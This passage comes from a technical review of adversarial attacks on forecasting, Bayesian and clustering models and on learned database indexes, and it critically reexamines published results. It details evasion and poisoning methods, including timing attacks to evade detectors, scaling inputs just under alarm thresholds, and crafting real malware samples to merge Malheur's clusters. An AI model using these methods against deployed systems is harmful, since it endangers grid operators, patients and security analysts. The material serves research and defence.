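One of the competing attacks raises or lowers the forecast directly instead of maximising squared error. It changed the average MSE by only −0.1% to 1.1%. But it also leaves some inputs unaltered and has to guess the direction for the rest, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

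The unified attack respects the rule that the past can't change, but an attacker could not run it live. To choose the change for one reading, it uses windows that contain later readings, along with the true values being forecast. The results are therefore best read as a measure of how sensitive the models are to consistent tampering.

### Choosing when to attack a live stream

An attacker working in real time has only recent data and must act as each reading arrives. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, studied this case with a neural network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead. Their attacker knows the model but alters fewer than 10% of the time steps.

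The attack chooses its moments using a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. When the current interval is among the widest 10% of recent intervals, the attack alters the input with FGSM or a repeated version of it.

The paper describes these as moments when the model is highly confident. That seems backwards, because a wide interval normally means the model is uncertain, as the paper explains when it introduces the intervals. Many of the chosen moments fell in periods of peak demand.

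On data scaled from 0 to 1, with changes of up to 0.05, the repeated attack produced a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) of 0.280 on one household dataset. A rival attack that didn't choose when to attack reached 0.129 at a similar attack rate. The repeated attack's RMSE was at most 2.17 times the rival's on this dataset and 2.42 times on a set of 25 Texan homes. The gap was smaller with larger changes. At 0.15, the repeated attack reached 0.310 on the first dataset and the rival reached 0.287.

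According to the abstract, the attack can increase the prediction error by up to 2.42 times. This figure compares two attacks, not an attacked model with a clean one, and covers only the attacked steps. Because the attack targets steps where the model's predictions are uncertain, the errors there would probably have been larger than average even without an attack. Separating the attack's effect from the choice of steps would require the model's error on the same steps without the attack.

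An attack on a tenth of the stream can't spoil every forecast. If the other 90% were perfect, an RMSE of 0.280 on the attacked steps would come to about 0.09 over the whole stream. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues are probably right that a few errors at peak demand can matter more than many at quiet times, but neither RMSE nor coverage measures the consequences of errors.

Choosing when to attack also made the attack harder to detect. A detector's F1 score combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. For FGSM at 0.05 on the first dataset, this score fell from 0.369, which was already poor, to 0.165.

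### Forecasters with an internal state

Some forecasters keep a running summary of the series, called a state, which they update with each reading. Anand and Pappas (2026) analysed one such model, Spacetime, in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*. In a simplified linear version, the forecasts are Hu, where u is the list of past readings and H is a fixed matrix. If the attacker's change to u has a Euclidean length of at most 1, the largest possible change in the forecasts is exactly the largest singular value of H, which is the largest factor by which H can lengthen any input.

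Given readings a and then b, the trend model from the earlier example forecasts 2b − a for the next step and 3b − 2a for the one after. The largest singular value of its coefficient table is about 4.24. The attacker reaches it by lowering a by 0.53 and raising b by 0.85, which raises the two forecasts by 2.23 and 3.60.

The formula also shows that models whose state grows at each step are fragile. If the state grows by 5% per step, a disturbance becomes 60 times larger after 84 steps, whereas only about 1% of it is left if the state shrinks by 5% per step. The worst-case error can grow exponentially with the length of the input window or with how far ahead the model forecasts, depending on which part of the model is unstable.

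In their experiments, Anand and Pappas let the attacker alter the inputs in any way, however large the change, as long as a detection score stayed below the threshold that triggers an alarm. The defence was adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model and retrains it on the altered inputs with the correct answers. They trained three versions of the model on one customer's hourly electricity use. The undefended model had a mean absolute error of 48 on unaltered inputs.

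| Limit on the attacker in training and testing | Length of the attack | Mean absolute error under attack | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network that checks whether inputs look normal | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| A fixed size | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |
| An alarm based on forecast errors | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |

The paper calls the first version the most robust, by about 10% over the second, because it has the lowest error per unit of attack. A grid operator would care more about total error, and the first version is the worst of the three by that measure because its detector lets through the largest attacks. The table doesn't show how much adversarial training helped, because the paper doesn't report the error under attack for the model without adversarial training on this dataset.

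Three other datasets allow that comparison, and the benefit was small. On San Francisco traffic, training lowered the attacked error by 5% and raised the clean error by 6%. On river flow, the attacked error fell by 16%, but the clean error fell by 31%, so the gap between them widened. On US births, both errors fell by about 3%. At least part of the improvement seems to come from extra training rather than from resistance to attacks.

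The same study describes an attack that needs no access to the model. The attacker multiplies every recent reading by the same number, chosen so that the forecast error stays just below the alarm threshold. In the trend example, readings of 3 and 4 give a forecast of 5. If the alarm goes off at an error of 1, the attacker multiplies both readings by slightly less than 1.2, and the forecast rises to just under 6.

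On the three extra datasets, this simple attack caused between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much error as PGD. The gap reflects how the researchers set up PGD more than it reflects the use of gradients. PGD's steps were so small that it stopped long before using the full perturbation allowed, and on river flow the error under PGD was lower than the clean error reported for the same model. The simple attack also requires knowing the threshold and the true future values, or good estimates of them.

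### Large pretrained forecasters

Some newer forecasting models train on huge collections of time series from many fields and predict new series without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) attacked six of them, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, on data from energy, weather, transport, healthcare, sales and web traffic. The study links robustness to sparse model structures and to pretraining on several tasks at once.

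Pretrained forecasting models could change who can carry out an attack. A company that trains its own forecaster can try to keep it secret. If many companies use the same pretrained model and its weights are public, an attacker can compute exact gradients on their own computer and use them against all the companies.

### Attacks on stated uncertainty

A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution for each prediction, so an attacker can distort the model's confidence as well as its answer. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) developed attacks on both in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Their methods need only random samples from the model's predictions and an estimate of how those predictions change with the input, so they also work when the distribution of predictions has no exact formula.

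The attack on the answer moves the average prediction towards a target. On three real datasets, the researchers aimed every test prediction at twice the average value in the training data. This is an indiscriminate attack with a specific error in mind. Success means that the distance to the target shrinks:

| Dataset | No attack | Inputs moved by up to 0.2 | Inputs moved by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
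| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Californian house values | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

At the larger limit, the model valued practically every Californian district at twice the average.

These distances depend on how the features are scaled. In a synthetic test with weights of about −1 and 2, Arce and colleagues report that moving an input by 0.2 raised the prediction from −0.5 to 1.9. By the formula for linear models, a move of that size should shift the prediction by at most 0.45, so the 0.2 was probably measured on rescaled features. The same limit of 0.2 may therefore allow a much larger change in one study than in another.

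The attack on confidence instead raises the predictive variance that BayesClean uses, which is the sum of the label noise variance and the uncertainty about the coefficients. The attacker can't change the label noise through the inputs, but can raise the uncertainty about the coefficients by moving an input away from the training data. For the five points of the running example, with a noise variance of 1 and no prior information, the predictive variance at x is 1 plus the leverage of x. Moving an input from 4 to 5 raises the variance from 1.6 to 2.1. With 100 copies of each point, the same move raises it only from 1.006 to 1.011.

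Arce and colleagues expected the attack to have little effect on a model trained on plenty of data, so they tested it on one trained on just ten observations. Even then, moving an input by 1 wasn't enough to produce the fourfold variance they wanted. The attacker also can't make a linear model of this kind more confident than the label noise allows.

When a model has several features, an attacker can change the uncertainty reported with a prediction without changing the prediction itself. If the weights are −1 and 2, raising the features by 2 and 1 leaves the prediction unchanged but can move the input far from the training data, where the reported uncertainty is larger. The MSE would stay the same, but a doctor might well ignore a correct dose shown with a very wide range around it.

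In one experiment's scenario, a winery reports false measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network to predict wine quality. Changing the inputs by 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the wine would score above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 90%. This attack is targeted because it concerns one wine, but the method would work on any number of inputs.

As partial defences, Arce and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap between features, protecting the most influential ones, and keeping details of the model secret. They tested secrecy on the winery example, where the attacker wanted to raise the wine's predicted value from about 1.4 to 3. Hiding the network's architecture made almost no difference to the attack. An attacker with only a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73, and one who knew only the seven most useful of the eleven features missed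 it by 0.43. An attacker who knew only the seven least useful features fell 1.36 short, so hiding the most useful features would have protected this model far better than hiding its design.

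## Indiscriminate attacks on clustering

Clustering algorithms group similar items without using labels. Security analysts use them to sort malicious programs into families, and companies use them to divide customers into market segments. The data often come from open sources, so an attacker can add false items that spoil the groups. For example, anyone can upload a program to a public malware-scanning service.

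### Two ways to group six numbers

Two common algorithms, k-means and single linkage, both split the points 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 into {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8}, but by different methods.

k-means looks for a fixed number of centres, k, that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. With k = 2, the centres settle at 1 and 7.

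Single linkage starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest members. The user chooses a cut-off and ignores all merges at distances above it. At a cut-off of 1.5, the points within each group merge because the gaps between them are 1, but the two groups stay separate because the gap between 2 and 6 is 4.

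Neither algorithm trains a model and then applies it to new inputs. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) point out in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that an attacker can therefore act only by manipulating the data being grouped, which allows poisoning but not evasion.

### What counts as damage without true answers

A grouping of customers can't be checked against a true answer the way a predicted house price can be checked against the sale price. A clustering output is "inaccurate" only if it differs from what the clean data would have produced, and that clean grouping may itself be poor. Suppose the six points were really one malware family, and the gap in the middle existed only because nobody had collected the samples in between. False points that joined the two halves would then improve the result but still count as a successful attack.

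With that caveat, the attacker's problem is

maximise over P: d(C(D), C(D ∪ P) restricted to D)

where D is the clean data, P the added points, C the grouping that the algorithm returns, and d a distance between groupings. The restriction means that only the original points count. Otherwise the places where the false points ended up would affect the score.

Biggio and colleagues call this poisoning and class it as indiscriminate. They distinguish it from obfuscation, which is targeted because the attacker alters chosen samples to hide them in an existing cluster and tries to leave the other clusters unchanged. A backdoor in a clustering model is even less indiscriminate, because it works only if ordinary inputs still end up in their usual clusters and the owner notices nothing.

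### Measuring the distance between two groupings

Cluster names are arbitrary, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of points instead. They build a co-membership matrix for each grouping, with a 1 wherever two points share a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The distance is

d = √(sum of the squared differences between the two matrices)

Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so if c pairs have changed status, d² = 2c.

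The Rand index measures the same thing on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree:

Rand index = 1 − c / (n(n − 1)/2) = 1 − d² / (n(n − 1))

Six points make 15 pairs. The clean clustering has two groups of three, so 6 pairs are together and 9 are apart. If an attack merges the groups, those 9 pairs are also together, so d² is 18 and the Rand index is 6/15 = 0.4.

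Unlike the MSE, which compares predictions with the truth, the Rand index compares one output with another. Breakdown points don't carry over directly, because the MSE has no upper limit whereas the Rand index can't fall below zero. For this dataset, the Rand index can't fall below 0.4, because no regrouping of the six points changes more than nine of their 15 pairs. A Rand index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest value that the clean grouping allows.

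With many small clusters, the Rand index barely changes. Suppose 100 points form 50 clusters of two, and an attack splits every cluster into single points. Only 50 of the 4,950 pairs of points have changed, so the Rand index is still 0.99. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) handles this better. It is 1 when two groupings are identical and around 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. In both examples, AMI is 0.

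If "indiscriminate" literally means that every output is wrong, the definition is too easy to satisfy in clustering. If the original clusters are {0, 1, 2} and {6, 7, 8}, moving only the point 2 to the second cluster changes which points each of the six is grouped with. As in regression, a useful definition needs a tolerance, such as the share of a point's relationships to other points that may change before the result becomes useless to the analyst.

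### Bridges and outliers

The two algorithms have different weaknesses. An attacker can defeat single linkage by adding points at 3, 4 and 5, which fill the gap in steps of 1 and join everything from 0 to 8 into one cluster. k-means still separates the original groups when these points are added, but a single point at 100 defeats it. Keeping the groups apart would put 100 in a cluster with 6, 7 and 8 and make the sum of squared distances very large, so k-means gives 100 its own centre and the other six points share the second centre.

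| Points added | Rand index, single linkage cut at 1.5 | Rand index, k-means with two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 |

Single linkage is robust to the outlier only because the cut-off is a fixed distance. If the user instead asked for exactly two clusters, single linkage would also put 100 in one cluster and everything else in the other.

More clean data gives little protection against the bridge. When each original point is copied 100 times, the same three false points still join the groups, at a poisoning fraction of 0.5%. For k-means, the false point has to be further out when there is more clean data, above about 15.5 with six clean points and above about 80.6 with 600. A false point at 100 still works with 600 clean points.

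Limiting the inputs protects k-means much more than single linkage. Biggio and colleagues confine false points to a fixed range, such as the smallest box that contains the data. Here the box runs from 0 to 8, which rules out the false point at 100, and no one or two points inside it can change how k-means groups the original points. The bridge used against single linkage lies entirely inside the box, so the limit doesn't block it. This fits the researchers' untested guess that algorithms based on averages might resist poisoning better than single linkage.

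### Why bridging can produce more clusters

Dutrisac and Skillicorn described bridging in 2008, and Biggio and colleagues later turned it into a search procedure. If single linkage has found k clusters, the cut has removed k − 1 links. The attacker considers only the midpoints of those links, adds a point at the most damaging one, and repeats. In the most thorough version, the attacker reruns the clustering for every candidate. Two faster versions estimate the result by assuming that the bridge will succeed.

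The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything, but they also gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. After each false point was added, the algorithm could choose whichever cut gave the grouping closest to the clean one.

| Data | Clean points | False points | Clusters before | Clusters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two banana-shaped clouds | 80 | 20 | 4 | 7 to 14 |
| Malware network traffic | 475 | 25 | about 9 | about 20 to 25 with the best attacks |
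| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 10 | 3 | 100, the most allowed |

It seems odd that building bridges leaves more clusters than before, but the six-point example shows why. After the attacker adds 3, 4 and 5, every gap is 1, so the only choices are one big cluster or nine single points. The single points change 6 of the original pairs and the big cluster changes 9, so a defender who wants to stay close to the clean grouping picks the fragments, for a Rand index of 0.6. (Two false points, at 3⅓ and 4⅔, would also bridge the gap at a cut-off of 1.5. But a defender who lowered the cut-off to 1.2 would get the original groups back.)

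For the digits, two false images among about a thousand were enough to push the number of clusters to its limit. The most fragmented digit was split into about 34 pieces, nearly all of which contained only one kind of digit. This count ignores the size of the pieces, so a cluster that lost 33 single images would have the same count as one that broke into 34 equal parts, even though the first would be far less harmful.

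Random false points had no effect on the malware or digit data, because each one became its own cluster, but they did noticeable damage to the two-dimensional data. The digit data have 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and a random point in that space is far from everything else. High-dimensional data are therefore safe from randomly placed points, though an attacker who chooses points carefully can still do damage.

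The obfuscation experiment used the same digits. The attacker altered 100 images of a 3 so that they would be clustered with the 6s. This worked with moderate changes, which left the images still looking like 3s, because some altered images sat between the two clusters and formed a bridge connecting the rest to the 6s. Larger changes worked less well because they moved the altered images closer to the 6s and removed the bridge.

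### Poisoning a malware-clustering tool

An attacker can easily calculate a midpoint between two feature lists, but needs a real program that produces those features. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) addresses this problem in an attack on Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. Each feature records whether a program performed a certain kind of action.

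The researchers required every false sample to be working malware, since a harmless file might never enter a malware collection. The attacker starts from an existing malicious program and can only add actions, because removing one might break it. To build a bridge between two programs, the attacker copies one and adds actions from the other until the copy is about equally far from both. Sometimes the copy ends up further from both programs than the two are from each other, and the bridge fails. The attacker knows the data, the features and the cut-off distance.

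The researchers tested the attack on 3,131 malware samples that Malheur's developers had released in 2009, using half of them to set the cut-off. The tool found 40 clusters without poison, 5 when the attacker injected 2% and one at 5%. The number of clusters had risen in the 2013 experiments. It probably fell here because the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance, so the tool could not respond to the bridges by splitting the data into smaller clusters, and the bridges merged the existing ones.

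The attack was weaker on 657 samples from 2013. It merged some clusters and then stalled because the remaining bridges were too long. Biggio and colleagues suggest the attack was weaker because the attacker had fewer features to work with, but the difference was small (78 versus 85), so this may not be the whole explanation.

They also understate the damage on the newer samples. They read the reported distance of 250 as 250 changed pairs, but by their own formula, a distance of d means d²/2 changed pairs. That gives 31,250 of the 53,956 pairs among the 329 programs in the test half, or 58%, which corresponds to a Rand index of 0.42.

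The study also helps with the problem of missing true answers, because antivirus software had already labelled the malware by family. One version of the attack ignored these labels and maximised the distance from the clean grouping, while another used them to minimise the agreement between clusters and families. The two did similar damage, so distance from the clean grouping was a reasonable stand-in for real harm, at least for this tool.

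### Altering data that are already there

*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) studies an attacker who changes existing samples instead of adding new ones. The attacker can see the data but doesn't know which clustering algorithm the victim uses, and can only submit altered data and look at the resulting clusters.

The attack is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a random set of small changes, mixes it with earlier attempts, mutates the result, and tends to build on the attempts that changed the clustering most. A penalty discourages large changes and changes to many values. To use fewer queries, the attack pushes samples from one cluster towards the centre of another. Cinà and colleagues prove that the search almost surely reaches the best possible attack eventually, but they stopped it after 110 queries, so the proof gives little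 information about the attacks they ran.

The researchers tested k-means++ (k-means with better starting centres), spectral clustering and Ward's hierarchical method on photographs of clothes, planes, frogs and cars. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how well two clusterings agree, fell for all three algorithms as the allowed changes grew. Attacks designed on one sample of clothing images also worked on another, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data.

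The scores include the altered samples, so they mix the attack's effect on how untouched data is clustered with the changes to the altered samples themselves. If the attacker alters a picture of a boot to bring it closer to the shirts, grouping it with the shirts may be reasonable. The poisoning experiments of 2013 and 2014 scored only untouched data.

A smaller test comes closer to isolating the harm to other data. The attacker altered one image of a handwritten digit, and the harm was measured by how many images ended up in the wrong cluster. With Ward's method and 8 × 8 images of 4s and 1s, changing about 7 of one image's 64 pixels misplaced 24 images. An earlier attack by Chhabra and colleagues also misplaced 24, but it changed 14 pixels and used brightness values outside the valid range. With k-means++, the new attack misplaced only 2 items in a dataset of wheat seeds and 5 in one of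 hand postures. Because the datasets differ, this only weakly supports the idea that k-means is harder to poison.

Cinà and colleagues also attacked ensemble clustering, one of the few possible defences that anyone has tested against a deliberate attacker. Their ensembles ran several clusterings and kept the one with the best-separated groups. Ensembles are known to cope better with random noise, but the attack still significantly lowered the quality of both ensembles they tested on posts about baseball and guns from online discussion groups.

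### When convex clustering keeps its groups

Attacks on k-means and single linkage are hard to analyse because a tiny change in the data can suddenly change the grouping. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, chose convex clustering, which always has a single best solution. It gives every point xᵢ its own centre yᵢ and minimises

½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

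The first sum keeps centres near their points. The second pulls every pair of centres together with weight wᵢⱼ, and γ sets the overall strength. Points whose centres coincide form a cluster.

The researchers derive a range of γ values guaranteed to preserve the clean grouping after the data change. In their example, the points 0, 2, 10 and 14 form the groups {0, 2} and {10, 14}. They calculate that the third point can move anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 without changing the groups. But the safe range for γ shifts as the point moves, so this result assumes that the user can choose γ again after the attack. If γ stays at 2.5, a safe value for the clean data, the same conditions guarantee the grouping only when the third point is between 9 and 19.

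The guarantee covers both deliberate and random changes. But a defender who has only the attacked data can't use it as an alarm, because checking its conditions requires knowing the clean grouping.

The attack is a bilevel problem, like poisoning in regression, with the clustering algorithm at the inner level. Zheng and Li tested it on one measurement from 100 iris flowers, shifting the values of five of them by the same amount. Shifts between −1.15 and 4.30 changed nothing. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster and d² jumped from 0 to 1,128. At −6.45, the worst shift within the allowed limit of 7, d² reached 4,974, meaning half of all pairs had changed. Regression rarely jumps like this, since a least-squares line moves a little with every small change in a label.

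Zheng and Li also question whether d² is a good measure of damage, because it doesn't always rise as more points move. If a cluster of four loses two points to a cluster of one, d² is 12, and it is still 12 if the cluster loses three. They treat this as a flaw, but the unchanged value may be correct. After three points have moved, there is still one cluster of four and one single point. Apart from the names of the clusters, only two points have swapped places.

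Their experiments favour a measure based on the Rand index over one based on normalised mutual information, a relative of AMI. But 1 minus the Rand index is d² divided by n(n − 1), so it has the same supposed flaw.

### Defences built for outliers

Newer work on robust clustering mostly deals with data that are unrepresentative by chance, not with data altered by attackers. In *Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering*, Malik, Kargin and Hassibi (2026) choose centres that do well even if the true data differ from the observed data by up to some amount r, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is roughly the root mean squared distance one would have to move the observed points to turn them into the true ones.

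In practice, a point can belong partly to several clusters. If πₖ is the share of point x that belongs to centre μₖ, the method minimises the average over all points of

Σ πₖ ‖x − μₖ‖² + ‖x − Σ πₖμₖ‖² / (γ − 1)

where γ, which is unrelated to the γ of convex clustering, is above 1 and sets how cautious the method is. As γ grows, the second term vanishes and the method becomes ordinary k-means.

Malik and colleagues added random outliers to real datasets and measured how many each method found among the points furthest from their centres. These are average shares with 5% outliers:

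| Data | Clusters | k-means++ | Trimmed k-means++ | Distributionally robust k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points from the NIPS dataset | 20 | 70% | 88% | 100% |
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 10 | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 20 | 67% | 98% | 89% |

Trimmed k-means++ discards the worst-fitting points, much as TRIM does in regression, and requires the number of points to discard as an input. The new method doesn't need that number, which is an advantage, but it performed worse than trimming in the last row of the table.

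In another test, the researchers added random noise to 40% of 2,000 clothing images. The new method sorted 84% of the images correctly on average, compared with 63% for k-means++. Their best runs were almost equal, at 87% and 85%, so most of the gain came from avoiding bad runs.

The outliers and noise in these tests were random rather than chosen by an attacker, and the evidence for trimmed k-means++ in this comparison has the same limit. The theory for outliers also assumes that they are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the r it requires grows with how far away that distribution is, which an attacker can choose. In the six-point example with a false point at 100, r would have to be about 35 for the guarantee to cover the clean data, which span only 8.

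The method doesn't prevent the attack in this example either. For any γ, the unaveraged objective is at most 2,246 with centres at 0 and 100, but more than 5,000 with any two centres that separate some of the six original points. The best solution therefore still puts all six in one cluster, however cautious the user is. The false point also escapes detection, because the method checks for outliers among the points furthest from their centres, and the false point is very close to its own.

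## Measuring severity in systems that are in use

A bad prediction does harm only when someone acts on it. For example, an owner who sells a house at a valuation that is too low could lose thousands of pounds. To estimate the harm from a model's errors, we need to know how the errors are distributed, what decision each prediction feeds into, how much harm a wrong decision does, and how many decisions people make before they notice the attack and repair the model.

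### From errors to costs

The harm from an attack is the extra cost of the decisions it changes:

harm = Σ (cost with the attacked model − cost with the clean model)

The sum runs over every decision from the start of the attack until recovery. Subtracting the clean model's cost excludes the cost of mistakes that would have happened without the attack. Some terms can be negative because an attack can accidentally correct a prediction.

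The MSE can't replace this sum, partly because it ignores the direction of errors. Suppose one attack makes a model overestimate demand by 2 units on 100 occasions, and another makes it underestimate demand by 2 units on 100 occasions. The MSE over those occasions is 4 in both cases. If overestimates cost 1 per unit and underestimates cost 5, the first attack costs 200 and the second costs 1,000.

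The same prices change the ranking of attacks on the five points of the running example:

| False point | Fitted line | Total overestimate | Total underestimate | MSE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 0.5 + 0.5x | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 15.5 |
| (0,4) | 1.5 + 0.5x | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| (2,0) | x − 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 8.3 |

The first two attacks have the same MSE, but one costs nearly three times as much as the other. The attack with (2,0) costs more than the one with (0,4), even though its MSE is about a seventh as large.

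Squaring may also give large errors too much weight. One error of 10 adds as much to the MSE as 100 errors of 1. But if harm is proportional to the size of the error, the 100 small errors do ten times as much harm in total as the single large one.

### How long the attack lasts

If an attack does roughly the same damage every day, the total is about

decisions per day × extra cost per decision × (days to detection + days to recovery)

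plus the cost of the repair itself. An obvious attack that costs £1,000 a day and takes three days to find and fix costs £3,000. A subtle one that costs £200 a day and lasts for 30 days costs £6,000.

We can work out roughly how this trade-off behaves. Suppose a valuation company's errors have a standard deviation of £20,000 and average zero, and an attacker lowers every valuation by s. The company compares its valuations with sale prices and raises an alarm when the average error over n sales is more than three standard errors from zero. A standard error is £20,000/√n, so the company needs about

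n = 9 × (20,000/s)²

sales to notice. If s is £20,000, that takes 9 sales. If s is £2,000, it takes 900.

If every seller accepts the valuation and loses the full amount of the shift, the larger shift costs sellers £180,000 in total before the alarm and the smaller one £1.8 million. A shift a tenth of the size does ten times as much damage because it lasts a hundred times as long. This assumes that the cost is proportional to the shift. If small shifts cost almost nothing, the advantage of a subtle attack shrinks or disappears.

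Detection also can't start until someone learns the true values. An electricity company knows the actual demand soon after the hour it forecast, but a valuation company has to wait until a house sells, which can take months. During that time it may publish thousands more valuations.

Evasion stops doing damage once the false inputs stop, but a poisoned model stays wrong until its owner retrains it on clean data or goes back to an older version. The owner first has to work out which data or version is clean.

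### Warfarin doses

The case study by Jagielski and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm than most work on poisoning, because it translates the MSE into doses of warfarin. They poisoned 20% of the training set with their optimised attack and compared the doses that the clean and poisoned models predicted. Their table gives quantiles of the change in dose, so 90% of patients had a change at least as large as the 0.1 quantile.

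| Share of patients | Smallest change in dose, LASSO | Smallest change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

The paper's text calls some of these figures averages. For instance, it understates the effect on 75% of patients by saying their doses were changed "by an average of 93.49%". In a table of quantiles, 93.49% is the smallest change among those patients, so the average must be higher. Even if every patient had only the smallest change consistent with the table, the average for that 75% would be about 170%.

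LASSO changed slightly more at the low end, where a patient might or might not notice the difference, but ridge regression had the more extreme changes at the top. Which model was worse therefore depends on which end is compared.

The table gives the size of each change but not its direction. Any change above 100% must be an increase, unless the model predicted an impossible negative dose. At least half of the patients would therefore have received a recommendation of more than double the original dose. For a patient with the median clean prediction of 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% gives a dose of about 72 mg a week.

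The paper lists the quantiles of the clean doses next to the quantiles of the changes, but each column is ordered separately. The clean doses run from 15.5 mg a week at the 0.1 quantile to 52.5 mg at the 0.9 quantile, and the patients on 52.5 mg were not necessarily the ones whose doses changed by 359%. The largest percentage changes are probably among patients on low doses, since an extra 40 mg is 258% of 15.5 mg but 76% of 52.5 mg.

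The attack also worked with less poison. At a poisoning fraction of 8%, the change was 75% for half of the patients.

These percentages measure only how far the attack moved the predictions. The researchers could also have reported how far the predictions ended up from the right doses. They kept only patients whose blood-clotting measurements were in the target range, so the recorded doses had worked.

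Nobody treated a patient with these predictions. In a clinic, a doctor might question a recommendation of 72 mg when nine out of ten clean predictions are at most 52.5 mg. Later blood tests would show that a dose was too high, but some patients could be harmed before then. The study shows that poisoning can produce dangerous recommendations, but it doesn't estimate how many would reach a patient or how many patients would bleed.

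### Databases that predict where a record is

The effect of a prediction error is much easier to measure in databases that use regression to find records. A database index finds the record that belongs to a key, such as a customer number. Traditional indexes, such as the B-tree, do this by following pointers down a tree. A learned index uses regression to predict the record's position in a sorted list, then searches around that position. A bad prediction makes the search longer but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

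Suppose the keys are 0, 10, 20 and 30, in positions 1 to 4. The line

position = 1 + 0.1 × key

fits them exactly. An attacker inserts the key 1, which takes position 2 and pushes the last three keys back by one. The new line is about 1.53 + 0.12 × key:

| Key | True position | Predicted position | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.74 | 0.26 |
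| 20 | 4 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 5 | 5.14 | 0.14 |

One false key has made every prediction inexact, so the attack is literally indiscriminate. The MSE has risen from 0 to 0.10, an infinite increase as a ratio. But if the database rounds each prediction to the nearest whole position, the attack has done almost no harm, because the database still finds four of the five keys immediately and misses the other by one place.

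Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) were the first to poison learned indexes, in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. Their attack raised the MSE of a single linear model by up to 100 times. They also attacked a recursive model index (RMI), in which one model passes each query to one of many small linear models. According to the paper's introduction, the error of the whole RMI rose by up to 300 times and that of an individual small model by up to 3,000 times, but the abstract gives 3,000 for both.

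Kornaropoulos and colleagues couldn't measure lookup times because the code for the original learned index wasn't public. They estimated that a database might have to read up to 10 times as many memory locations. This fits a 100-fold rise in the MSE if the database checks every position between the prediction and the record, because the typical error grows with the square root of the MSE.

A better search method, such as exponential search, makes the damage much smaller. It looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions away from the predicted position until it has passed the record, then repeatedly halves the range. An error of 10 positions takes about 4 doublings and an error of 100 takes about 7, and the halving phase grows in the same way. This 10-fold rise in the typical error, which is a 100-fold rise in the MSE, therefore less than doubles the number of steps.

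Measured lookup times are consistent with this. In March 2026, *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* reported that adding false keys equal to 4% of the clean ones raised the MSE by up to 10 times. At 20%, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long. Adding the same number of random keys barely affected lookup times, so the slowdown came from where the attacker put the keys, not just their number. The test used 1,000 clean keys and a single linear model, which is only one component of a full index.

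The same analysis calculates an upper bound on the MSE that any set of false keys could cause. Across 3,000 cases, this bound was at most 1.25 times the MSE from the standard attack, and 1.03 times on average. Most figures for the severity of an attack are only lower bounds. With an upper bound, a database owner who can tolerate a tenfold rise in the MSE can work out how many new keys to accept before checking or rebuilding the model.

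### Whole indexes

Results for complete indexes are more mixed. *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein, 2022) compared mean lookup times before and after poisoning for several regression models and two complete indexes, ALEX and the PGM-index. According to *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026), ALEX was not very sensitive to some of the attacks in these tests, but the datasets were fairly small and synthetic.

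Jue then tested ALEX on larger datasets. When the false keys were in the data from the start, lookups took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as on clean data. Some poisoned indexes were faster than clean ones, and Jue attributes most of the variation to noise. These false keys were chosen to maximise the MSE, with up to 20 false keys per 100 clean ones. An attack can therefore succeed by the usual measure, the MSE, without noticeably slowing lookups for users.

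Inserting keys while the index was running did more damage, with lookups up to 2.8 times slower at the peak. ALEX reorganises itself as new keys arrive, and the insertions repeatedly triggered this process. The slowdown often levelled off at a high value instead of going away.

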